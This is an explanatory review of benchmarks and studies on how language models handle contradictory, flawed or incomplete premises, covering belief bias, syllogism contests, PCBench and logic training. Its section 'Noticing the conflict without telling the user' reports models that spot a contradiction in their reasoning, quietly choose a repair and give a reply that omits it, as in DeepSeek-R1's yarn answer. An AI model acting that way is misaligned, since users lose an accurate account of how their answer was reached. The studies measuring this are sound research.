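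GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B applied the rule almost every time, whether or not the result made sense. On "if" arguments about categories, like the one about Lív, GPT-4o got only 0.22% of pairs right. Ambiguous place names can't explain that score, because those arguments contain none.

A "yes" is still defensible in classical logic. To test whether the question caused the failures, Chan and colleagues asked instead whether the conclusion was correct given the context and "commonsense knowledge", and introduced the second premise with "as a matter of fact". GPT-4o's score rose to 31.9% of pairs and Gemma's to 31.3%, while Llama 3 8B scored highest, at 69.1%. The original question accounts for some of the failures, but most of GPT-4o's and Gemma's failures remained when the question was about what is true rather than what follows.

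The models also knew the relevant facts, since the researchers had left out any city that a model failed to place. Most models did slightly better on cities they knew well, and common failures involved places such as Funafuti, the capital of Tuvalu. But Gemma, the most confident about which city belongs to which country, had the lowest score. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2002 experiment by Johnson-Laird and Byrne found that people, too, were more likely to avoid the absurd conclusion when they knew the places or things involved.

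The models' confidence is more encouraging. For the six models other than GPT-4o, the researchers measured the probability a model gave to "yes" whenever that was its answer. Llama 3 8B averaged 77% when the premises conflicted and 90% when they didn't, while Gemma averaged 98.0% and almost exactly 100%. All six models were less confident when they were wrong, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign of a latent ability to distinguish the two kinds of item. But the conflicting items pair Paris with France, while the consistent ones pair it with a country such as Germany, so the models may be responding differently to familiar pairs of words without detecting any contradiction.

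### Belief bias in language models

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Tests of this bias penalise a model for letting its knowledge affect its judgement, whereas RULEBREAKERS penalises it for ignoring what it knows. Version (a) of the whale argument can test for belief bias because it is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion. Someone who calls it invalid has probably judged the conclusion instead of the reasoning.

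One such answer proves little, because a person who calls every argument invalid would give it too. Researchers therefore test both valid and invalid arguments, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Belief bias appears as higher accuracy when logic and belief agree than when they conflict.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Dasgupta and colleagues reported that the content of a reasoning problem influenced models much as it influences people. Wu and colleagues found in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that models reasoned worse the further the premises departed from the real world. Eisape and colleagues (2024) compared people with Google's PaLM 2 models in *A systematic comparison of syllogistic reasoning in humans and language models*. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of that study, the models shared some human biases, but the larger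 models showed them less and reasoned more logically.

Newer models have continued in that direction. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, including a whale argument like version (a), and found that accuracy averaged 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed. The gap was less than two points for the four most accurate models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6) and largest for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, at 46.9 points.

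The figures for the weaker models are misleading, however. Half of the syllogisms use nonsense words, and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 items on which logic and belief "agree" are invalid arguments, and 58 of the 78 on which they "conflict" are valid. A program that rejected every argument without reading it would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, for an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, and this tendency to reject would alone produce about 43 of the 47 points of its measured bias. Gemma 3 27B tended to accept too many arguments, and its measured bias was negative.

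The result for the four best models doesn't have this problem, because they got nearly everything right in both groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same verdict on a syllogism and its nonsense version 99.2% of the time, compared with 81.0% for Llama 3.3 70B.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

In 2026, SemEval, a series of contests for language software, made belief bias the subject of its Task 11. Participants were asked to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of how plausible they were. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. Two of the four subtasks added irrelevant premises, and two covered 12 languages.

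The ranking combined accuracy with the "content effect", a measure of how unevenly a system's errors fall across the four kinds of argument. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{content effect})}$$

A system with 95% accuracy scores 95 if it has no content effect, but only about 40 if it has a content effect of three points. This scoring strongly favours systems that remove the content before judging the argument, and several participants built them. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that reduces each argument to its logical form and applies fixed rules to that form. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a model on arguments with placeholders in place of real words and report 96.34% accuracy. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100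 on the English validity subtask with a system that identifies the form of each syllogism and looks it up in the list of 24 forms that traditional logic accepts.

In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) let five combinations of model and prompt vote on each argument. The vote was right on 93.4% of the 960 training items. Plausibility also had little effect on these models, at least as a group. Their accuracy on valid arguments was 95.9% when the conclusion was believable and 96.0% when it was not, and on invalid arguments the difference was under two percentage points.

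The paper also shows that a high content effect can have causes other than content. When a vote was close, the system consulted Z3, a logic program that receives only the form of an argument, as extracted by a language model. Used alone, Z3 had a content effect of 26.3. The extraction often garbled valid arguments, so Z3 wrongly rejected almost half of them, but it wrongly accepted very few invalid ones. The formula counts that imbalance as a content effect, even though Z3 was about equally accurate on arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

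Task 11 provides almost no evidence about contradictions. Before judging an argument, Akinfaderin and Diallo had Z3 check whether its premises were consistent, because inconsistent premises would make every conclusion count as valid. One item in 960 failed the check. Normal syllogisms can never fail it, because their two premises share only the middle term, so the other term in each premise can always be interpreted in a way that makes that premise true. Any conflict between the premises must come from what the words mean, and a system that strips out the words can't detect it.

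### What models take "all" to mean

Some contradictions depend on the meaning of a logical word. Whether P1, P2 and P3 contradict each other without Moby depends on whether "all whales" implies that whales exist. It does in traditional logic but not in modern logic.

Task 11 follows the traditional reading. Akinfaderin and Diallo found seven training items whose validity depends on that reading, all labelled valid. Many recent models follow the modern reading. Zang and colleagues tested models on the 24 traditional forms and conclude that models move towards modern logic as they get larger, and that training them to reason at length speeds up the move.

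Nine of the 24 forms are valid only on the traditional reading. The table shows how many arguments of those nine forms each of Alibaba's Qwen3 models accepted, calculated from the model's two accuracy scores. The arguments are in English and are about things that exist.

| Qwen3 model | Without reasoning at length | With reasoning at length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 100% | 85% |
| 1.7B | 71% | 78% |
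| 4B | 82% | 56% |
| 8B | 71% | 6% |
| 14B | 72% | 33% |
| 32B | 77% | 41% |
| 30B-A3B | 4% | 25% |
| Next 80B-A3B | 1% | 2% |
| 235B-A22B | 0% | 6% |

Reasoning had a large effect on the models from 4B to 32B. With it, the 8B model went from accepting most of these arguments to rejecting nearly all of them. The effect of size is less clear. Among the first six models, the 32B model was no more modern than the 8B one. The big change comes with the last three, whose design uses only part of the network at a time. The 30B-A3B model accepted 4% of the arguments, while the slightly larger 32B model accepted 77%, so something other than size must be responsible.

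The pattern also varies between companies. Llama and Gemma models kept to the traditional reading at every size. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 83% of these arguments, while its later reasoning model o3 accepted none. Telling ordinary models to think step by step shifted them only partly toward the modern reading. Zang and colleagues found that training small models on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, did not reliably produce that reading either. They suggest that the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers.

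The main results appear to come from a prompt that began with a question about whether the terms were empty sets. This strong hint raised most models' scores under the modern reading, but it rarely changed which reading a model favoured.

If a test used P1, P2 and P3 as a contradictory item, GPT-4o would probably classify them as conflicting, while GPT-5 would probably classify them as compatible and be marked wrong, so an improvement in logic would lower the score. This is a prediction from these results, because Zang and colleagues asked whether conclusions follow, not whether premises conflict.

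### The cost of ignoring content

If someone says "Suppose all mammals live on land" and asks about whales, a model should set aside the fact that whales live in the sea. But it should use the fact that geese are birds to recognize the contradiction in the claim that Lív caught a goose but no bird. Training a model to set aside facts that conflict with a premise could make it worse at recognizing this kind of contradiction.

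Chan and colleagues tested this directly. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version further trained on logic problems. They also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in four ways: answering directly, reasoning step by step, translating the argument into symbols for a separate logic program (Logic-LM), and translating it into symbols and reasoning with them itself (SymbolicCoT). The last column is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, counting each rejected conclusion as a flag.

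| System | Correct on conflicting premises | Correct on consistent premises | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | 94.7% | 0.60 |
| The same, trained on logic | 20.7% | 97.2% | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct answer | 90.9% | 59.9% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 71.8% | 91.8% | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with Logic-LM | 32.6% | 94.6% | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with SymbolicCoT | 10.5% | 91.3% | 0.02 |

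The logic training raised the model's score by 2.5 points on consistent premises and lowered it by 45 points on conflicting ones. The model also became much worse at telling the two kinds apart, so a greater readiness to say "yes" doesn't fully explain the drop. The prompt had asked for common sense, so following classical logic doesn't justify the model's answers. Both methods that use symbols caused similar drops. When Logic-LM produced symbols that the logic program could run, it rejected only 6% of the conclusions from conflicting premises.

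This is good evidence that some ways of teaching logic make models miss contradictions of this kind. But it comes from one trained model, with no comparison model trained for as long on something else, so general damage from narrow training could explain part of the drop. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step in ordinary language, it improved overall, losing 19 points on conflicting premises but gaining 32 on consistent ones. That result doesn't suggest that careful reasoning and attention to content are incompatible.

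The low score that Poddar and colleagues report for "natural language understanding" is a consequence of their scoring, so it isn't further evidence that models have lost any understanding. The best models scored about 52%, no better than chance, while judging validity almost perfectly. But Poddar and colleagues never asked the models whether a conclusion was believable. They marked the answers about validity a second time, against the labels for believability. The two sets of labels agree on 82 of the 160 items, so a perfect judge of validity would get 51% on the second marking however well it understood the content.

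The trade-off isn't logically necessary either. A logic program misses the conflict about Anne because its input includes "A or B" and "not B" but not "A implies B". If the translation included "Everyone in Stockholm is in Sweden", the program would find the contradiction. The hard part is deciding which facts to include, because adding "No whale lives on land" to version (a) would rule out the supposition the user wanted to explore.

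A reasonable rule is to keep an everyday fact unless one of the premises contradicts it. "All mammals live on land" contradicts what we know about whales, so we set that knowledge aside. Neither premise about Lív contradicts the fact that geese are birds, so we keep that fact, and the two premises conflict. The rule doesn't settle every case. Given P1, P3 and P4, a reader could keep the fact that whales are mammals and report a contradiction, or decide that whales must be fish in this story.

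The newest model in the RULEBREAKERS experiments is a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. None of the four models with the least belief bias in Poddar and colleagues' study was tested on RULEBREAKERS, so it is unknown whether the trade-off persists in such models. A direct test would give the same model both kinds of task, asking where whales would live if all mammals lived on land, and then whether Lív could have caught a goose but no bird. The correct answers are "on land" and "no".

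## Noticing the conflict without telling the user

A model given contradictory premises has to detect the conflict, take it into account when it answers, and tell the user about it. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, given the four premises about Moby the whale, a model might detect the conflict, treat P1 as the mistake, and answer "no" without telling the user that the premises conflict.

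When instruction-tuned models answered "True" to contradictory chains of rules, Islam and colleagues interpreted this as ordinary chain completion. But a model that noticed the conflict and didn't mention it would give the same answer. Showing whether a model failed to notice the conflict or failed to report it requires free-form replies instead of one-word answers, and preferably the model's reasoning as well.

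### PCBench

Li and colleagues score free replies in PCBench, their benchmark of altered mathematics problems. The problems come from school exercises, Chinese college entrance exams and competitions. Some contain a contradiction, either an inserted premise (an altered copy of an existing one) or an altered inference (a false version of something the premises imply). Two other kinds of problem are closer to checking homework:

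- **Flawed partial solution:** the problem is sound, but the user supplies the start of a solution with an error in it and asks the model to finish.
- **Distracting question:** the user supplies a full solution with an error in it and asks about a different step.

The overall scores combine all four kinds of flaw. The benchmark has 100 problems for each kind at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 1,200 base problems. Each has three variants: the original, the flawed version, and the flawed version with an instruction to check the premises for errors.

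The unprompted critique rate is the percentage of flawed problems for which the reply identifies the flaw without that instruction. The prompted critique rate is the same percentage with the instruction. The table also gives the average reply length in tokens, for the easiest problems only.

| Model | Unprompted | Prompted | Length, original | Length, flawed | Length, flawed with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
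| **Without long reasoning** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 311 | 543 | 560 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% | 219 | 304 | 444 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.2% | 53.5% | 217 | 304 | 454 |
| Qwen3-30B | 24.8% | 61.8% | 249 | 337 | 534 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.7% | 70.0% | 255 | 347 | 522 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.6% | 59.9% | 257 | 339 | 591 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 195 | 219 | 278 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
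| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 1,116 | 1,665 | 1,786 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% | 414 | 669 | 494 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 35.3% | 70.1% | 1,529 | 3,629 | 1,776 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 32.4% | 60.5% | 1,310 | 3,039 | 1,770 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 26.8% | 57.2% | 1,573 | 3,735 | 2,517 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 956 | 2,590 | 1,014 |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% | 328 | 1,279 | 1,023 |
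| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 331 | 782 | 664 |

The average model reported about a quarter of the flaws without the instruction and about two thirds with it. The gap was largest for o4-mini, which also reported 99.0% of the contradictions in the ordering test when the prompt offered "INCONSISTENT" as an answer.

A high prompted rate shows that a model can find a flaw when it looks for one, but not that it found the flaw when nobody asked. Reply length gives some evidence of whether it did. GPT-4o's replies to flawed problems were only 12% longer than its replies to the originals, as one would expect if it usually noticed nothing. Replies from o4-mini more than doubled in length, so the flaws must have affected its work on many problems where it never mentioned them. The extra length could still come from confusion rather than clear recognition of the flaw.

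Reasoning models reported flaws unprompted about as often as other models did, averaging 25.9% compared with 25.3%. Each Qwen3 model's rate was 6 to 11 percentage points higher with its thinking mode on, but DeepSeek-R1 reported less than half as many flaws as DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model.

These rates measure how often models report a conflict, not how often they answer correctly. In one flawed partial solution, the user wrote that 20% of $75 is $30 but then subtracted the correct $15. DeepSeek-V3 used $15 in both places and reached the correct total. The reply still counted as a failure because it never pointed out the slip, which a student would probably want to know about.

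The judging model, o3-mini-high, was slightly stricter than the graduate students who marked 240 replies from each of two models. It rejected 30 of the 343 replies that the students accepted as valid critiques, and accepted only 3 that they rejected. The published rates may therefore be slightly too low, but the error is far too small to explain the gap between prompted and unprompted critique.

### Inserted premises and altered inferences

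Models reported inserted premises most often, altered inferences less often, and errors in partial solutions least often. DeepSeek-V3 reported inserted premises more than 55% of the time. Models also reported less often on harder problems. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

An inserted premise is easier to catch because it usually sits in the same text as a nearly identical sentence with a different number, and the model has to use one of the two numbers to solve the problem. In one problem, a school has twice as many boys as girls and also three times as many. It has 60 girls and one teacher for every five students, so the number of teachers is 36 using "twice" and 48 using "three times". DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the contradiction and chose "three times" because it was "more specific". This is a poor reason because both ratios are equally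 specific, but the user can see the choice and reject it.

An altered inference often conflicts with the other premises in a way that only a calculation reveals, and the answer may not depend on that inference. In the carnival problem, a model can find the total by adding up the dollar amounts, without using the sentence saying that Maryam raised less than Sarah. Similarly, "WEX is false" wasn't needed in the chains of rules. PCBench doesn't separately vary the number of steps needed to find the conflict and whether the answer depends on the altered statement, so it can't show which matters more.

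Models also fail to flag some inserted premises. One problem sets the price of a payphone call at $0.25 a minute, falling to $0.20 after 16 minutes, and then adds that each minute costs $0.30. DeepSeek-V3 ignored the last sentence without comment and answered $8.00 for a 36-minute call. The first price list is complete by itself, so a model can calculate the cost without using the conflicting sentence.

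### The yarn problem

In another altered inference, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn and her grandmother uses half a skein. A skein has 364 yards. An added premise is that Mariah used 182 yards, and the question is how much yarn they used altogether.

A quarter of 364 is 91, so Mariah can't have used 182 yards. The conflict involves three statements, and dropping any one of them removes it:

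| Statement dropped | Mariah | Her grandmother | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariah used 182 yards | 91 yards | 182 yards | 273 yards |
| Mariah used a quarter of a skein | 182 yards | 182 yards | 364 yards |
| A skein has 364 yards | 182 yards | 364 yards | 546 yards |

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning returns to the numbers repeatedly, suggests a mistranslation or a misprint, and at one point concludes that the two statements about Mariah contradict each other. It also considers whether 182 yards might be a quarter of the total. It then concludes that the quarter is a "distractor" and that the solver is probably meant to ignore it.

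The final reply gives 364 yards and mentions none of this. It also states that Mariah's 182 yards are half a skein, which contradicts the user's text. The original problem had no sentence about 182 yards, so its total was 273. Li and colleagues describe this behaviour as deciding on the user's behalf, because the user doesn't see the flaw or the choice the model made.

R1 had already worked out nearly everything it needed to give a better reply: "These numbers conflict. A quarter of a 364-yard skein is 91 yards, but the problem says Mariah used 182. If the quarter is right, they used 273 yards altogether. If the 182 is right, they used 364. If the skein length is wrong, they used 546. Can you check the original?"

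The other published example of this kind comes from o4-mini. In the problem, a campus starts the year with 10 students and the number doubles at the end of every month, but the number at the end of May is given as 10 multiplied by $2^3$. In its reasoning, o4-mini counted five doublings by the end of May and wrote that there might be "a slight mix-up". Its final reply mentions only three doublings and gives 70 additional students, whereas five doublings would have given 310.

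### Problems with a missing premise

Models behave similarly when a problem lacks information rather than containing a contradiction. A model has to invent a premise to answer such a problem, just as it has to discard one to answer the yarn problem, and the user needs to know about either change.

In an extreme example from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 only the question "What is the value of a?" R1 reasoned for several minutes and thousands of tokens, then answered 2. For a larger test, they removed one necessary number from each of 582 school problems and counted how often a model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the number.

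| Model | Length, complete problem | Length, number missing | Gap identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning training handle these problems better. That is true of most of the models they tested, but o1 had the highest score on this set, so reasoning training doesn't have to make a model worse at these problems.

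They also had GPT-4o judge whether each reasoning step from four open models expressed doubt that the problem could be solved. R1 expressed doubt in 95.5% of the problems with a missing number, on average by the second step, but identified the gap in its reply only 16.5% of the time. On 50 formulas with undefined variables, it expressed doubt every time but declined to answer in 6% of cases.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that R1 noticed something was missing and didn't tell the user, because a single passing doubt is enough to count. Reasoning models often question themselves, and Fan and colleagues give these rates only for problems with something missing. If R1 expressed similar doubts about half of the complete problems, its 95.5% would mean much less.

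### How many noticed flaws go unreported

The yarn and campus examples are hand-picked, and PCBench doesn't count how often models notice a flaw but leave it out of their reply. The same group counted this in a later benchmark, *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). They tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed questions, most of them with images. For the five models whose reasoning they could examine, they judged the reasoning and the final reply separately.

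| Model | Flaw noticed in reasoning | Flaw reported in reply | Noticed flaws missing from reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 32% | 37% |
| GLM-4.6V | 42% | 16% | 63% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 44% | 15% | 68% |

On average, the models left 46% of the flaws they mentioned in their reasoning out of their replies. They were about equally good at noticing flaws and differed mainly in how many they told the user about.

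The same figures also show that when the models didn't report a flaw, it was usually because they hadn't noticed it, judging by their visible reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to report 60% of the flaws, and its reasoning mentioned only about a quarter of those. For Doubao, the share was about a third. Many of the questions involve blurred or altered images, where a flaw can be hard to see, so the share might be different for text alone.

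These models are newer than those in PCBench, and several still missed most contradictions stated within the text. GPT-5.2 reported 24.8% of them and GPT-5.1 17.9%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B reported 83.1%. Unlike PCBench, this study also measured false alarms. For seven models, Li and colleagues compared 639 flawed questions with the originals, after removing any originals that had faults of their own:

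| Model | Flaws reported | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55.7% | 20.3% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.3% | 2.0% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6% | 21.8% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2% | 0.9% | 0.24 |

The large Qwen model's lead almost disappears once false alarms count against it. It flags nearly one in five sound questions as flawed, which most users would find tiresome. Claude and Gemini miss more flaws, but what they flag is almost always a real flaw.

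In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for films, news, local businesses, products and books. Some requests contradict themselves or the user's records, while others depend on missing or unavailable information. In one request, the user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes.

GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reported 58% to 60% of the flaws unprompted. Two older Llama 3.1 models reported 19% and 23%, so models have improved at this kind of task. These figures aren't comparable with PCBench's, because the tasks and flaws are different. When the newer models reported a flaw, they usually located it correctly. Chen and colleagues based these rates on the final replies alone, so the roughly 40% of flaws that the newer models didn't report may include some that they noticed.

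In the same study, critiques were best at intermediate reasoning lengths and worse when the reasoning was very long. A confusing request could cause both the long reasoning and the poor critique, so this doesn't show that long reasoning does harm. The MMPCBench study varied the amount of reasoning directly, although with only 120 flawed questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of flaws it reported rose from 39.3% to 46.7%, and the share it noticed but didn't report fell from 27% to 19%.

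### Why models leave the conflict out

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is training, because models learn mainly from problems with sound premises and later training favours replies that complete the task. They offer this as a conjecture and don't test it.

Training could plausibly explain why a model notices a conflict without telling the user. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. If every problem in the training set has a correct answer, the model is never rewarded for objecting to a problem, but it is sometimes rewarded for choosing the most likely reading and continuing.

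A small experiment by Fan and colleagues supports part of this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model without long reasoning, on just 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. Afterwards, it wrote longer replies to school problems and identified missing numbers less often. A model can evidently pick up the habit from a few examples. The experiment doesn't show how R1 acquired it, because Qwen learned by copying R1's responses, not by being rewarded for completed answers.

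The differences between companies also suggest that training plays a role. In MMPCBench, models of different sizes from the same family had similar overall scores, while scores differed widely between families. But this doesn't show which part of training is responsible.

Uncertainty is another possible explanation. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five small reasoning models unanswerable mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or had no solution. The instruction was not enough to make the models abstain reliably. Abstention rates ranged from 16.9% for a small DeepSeek model to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B.

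Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning behind failed answers and asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, which they often could. However, that question reveals that the problem has a flaw, much as PCBench's instruction hints at one, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the model had already detected the flaw.

The models' internal activity provides better evidence. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier trained on this activity could distinguish answerable problems from unanswerable ones with over 80% accuracy for most models. When the researchers interrupted the models and asked for an answer, those that later failed to abstain were also less confident in "I don't know" than those that abstained correctly. A model that is only partly confident that a problem is flawed may go on solving it even if its training never favoured completed answers.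 The two explanations are compatible, though, because training on sound problems could also reduce that confidence.

A model may also assume the conflict is a typing error. R1's reasoning about the yarn mentions a misprint, and o4-mini similarly refers to a "mix-up". Nearly every problem in PCBench looks like an exam question, and students who find a misprint in an exam often pick the most likely reading and carry on.

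This explains why a model chooses a repair but not why it doesn't tell the user about it. Someone who corrected a typing error in a friend's calculation would normally mention it. To explain why the model doesn't, we also have to assume that it responds as if the user were an examiner who wants only a number, which makes this explanation similar to the one about training.

The lengths of R1's replies fit this combined account. On the easiest problems, a flaw raised the average length from 956 tokens to 2,590, but the instruction to report errors lowered it to 1,014. R1 apparently used much of the extra reasoning to work out which answer was intended, which was unnecessary once it could report the flaw.

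## Training and tools that check premises first

Training a model on contradictory problems might teach it to stop when premises conflict, if training on sound problems is what teaches it to continue. Bao and colleagues tried this in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (December 2025, revised 2026). Other researchers leave the model unchanged and pass the premises to a separate logic program, which can prove that the premises conflict if they are first translated correctly into formulas.

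### Logic inertia

The study first tests three small models, BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B. Each test item gives a few facts and rules about a person, such as Anne, who is cold, rough, young and nice. All three models scored 1.000 on ordinary items and 0.000 once the researchers added a fact that contradicted the others. Bao and colleagues use the term "logic inertia" for a model continuing a familiar line of deduction even though its premises have become inconsistent. They also report that GPT-4o sometimes outputs "not B" and then gives B as its conclusion.

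GPT-4o's behaviour is better evidence than the zero scores, because the model's conclusion contradicts a statement it wrote itself. The zeros depend partly on the marking rule, which requires the answer "False" to every question about contradictory premises, so a model that noticed the conflict but answered "True" would get no credit for the item.

The three models also failed when the premises didn't conflict. When the researchers removed a rule that some conclusions depended on, accuracy fell to between 0.25 and 0.30. The models had apparently learned which answers usually go with these stories and gave those answers whether or not the premises still supported them. "Inertia" may be a fair name for this.

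### The four stages of training

The training starts with 11,200 worked examples, some with consistent premises, some with a missing rule and some with a contradiction. Every example reply verifies the facts before drawing any conclusion. The model learns to imitate these replies by raising the probability it gives to each successive word in them.

Next comes preference training, which uses pairs of replies to the same problem. For a contradictory problem, the preferred reply detects the contradiction and halts, while the rejected reply declares the premises consistent and continues. The standard formula for this method, direct preference optimization, is

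$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a copy from before this stage, $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss shrinks as the model becomes more likely to halt, and less likely to continue, than the old copy. The model reply that Bao and colleagues print doesn't name the conflicting premises, so this stage trains the model to abstain more than to flag the conflict.

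The third stage penalises the model for treating equivalent wordings differently. "All whales are mammals" means the same as "Nothing that isn't a mammal is a whale", so exchanging one for the other shouldn't change the reasoning. The researchers feed the model the same written reasoning after each version of the rules and compare the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that it gives to the next word. The penalty is, up to a constant,

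$$D(p\,\|\,q)+D(q\,\|\,p), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 after one wording and 0.6 after the other, with "False" as the only alternative, the penalty is about 0.54.

The last stage is reinforcement learning against a symbolic checker, a short program that applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows. The model gets a reward of $r=+1$ for agreeing with the checker and $r=-1$ for disagreeing. Each update changes the probability of the model's reply in proportion to $r-b$, where $b$ is a running average of recent rewards. If $b$ is 0.8, $r-b$ is 0.2 for a correct reply and −1.8 for a wrong one, so the wrong reply leads to a larger change. Bao and colleagues argue that a model can't exploit errors in this reward, as it could with a reward based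 on human ratings, because the checker computes the right answer exactly. However, the checker is exact only relative to the "False" rule.

### What each stage did

| Model and training so far | Ordinary | Essential rule removed | Contradiction | Rules reworded 2–5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-1.5B** | | | | |
| Worked examples and preference training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Then the rewording penalty | 0.812 | 0.590 | 0.344 | 0.993 |
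| Then reinforcement learning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.773 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
| Worked examples only | 0.333 | 0.460 | 0.656 | 0.006 |
| Then the rewording penalty | 0.549 | 0.503 | 0.344 | 1.000 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The smaller model had a perfect score of 1.000 on contradictions before the last two stages. The rewording penalty cut that score to 0.344, and reinforcement learning restored it. Together, the two stages improved only the model's score on reworded rules, from 0.635 to 0.773.

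The drop may occur because a model can lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to the premises, as well as by learning which wordings are equivalent. A model that gave the same reply to every prompt would have no penalty, but it would never detect a contradiction. Bao and colleagues similarly conclude that the penalty suppresses differences between replies even when a change in the logic requires them.

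Preference training seems to have made the small model reliable on contradictions. With the worked examples alone, it scored 0.705 on contradictions and 0.988 on ordinary items. The results for Qwen3-8B don't show whether preference training does the same for a larger model. Reinforcement learning was very effective in those results. But neither model went through it without the rewording penalty first, so the penalty may be unnecessary.

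After the penalty, both models scored 0.344 on contradictions, and Qwen3-8B's earlier score of 0.656 is exactly 1 − 0.344. Models that always gave the same answer could produce this pattern, but only if some of the correct answers were "True", which the marking rule excludes. It may be a coincidence, but that is hard to believe when scores from two very different models match to three decimal places.

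### How far the evidence goes

All the items come from one template with 100 groups of problems, 80 for training and 20 for testing. If each test group counts as one independent case, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 0.84. More groups would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show that the model had learned to look for contradictions in general, because it may have learned only to recognise the kind of sentence this template uses to create them.

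In the published example, that sentence is "Anne is not cold or not nice". A good control would be "Anne is not green or not blue". It has the same form but is compatible with the statement that she is green or blue, so all four conclusions about her still follow. A model that halted at this sentence would be reacting to its form.

Bao and colleagues emphasise the gap between their 1.000 and GPT-4o's 56.0%, but GPT-4o's figure counts single questions rather than whole items. Each item has four questions, so GPT-4o could have got anywhere from none to 56% of the items fully right, depending on how its mistakes cluster. If the mistakes were independent, the figure would be $0.56^4$, or about 10%. Scoring GPT-4o by item therefore would not narrow the gap, but GPT-4o also hadn't been trained on thousands of examples in which contradictions call for "False".

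A model can be marked right without noticing a contradiction, so GPT-4o's score of 56.0% doesn't mean that it detected 56% of them. Of the 42 questions from contradictory items that the paper includes as a sample, 30 would have had the answer "False" even without the special rule. A model that missed every contradiction but otherwise reasoned perfectly would be marked right on those 30, or 71% of the sample.

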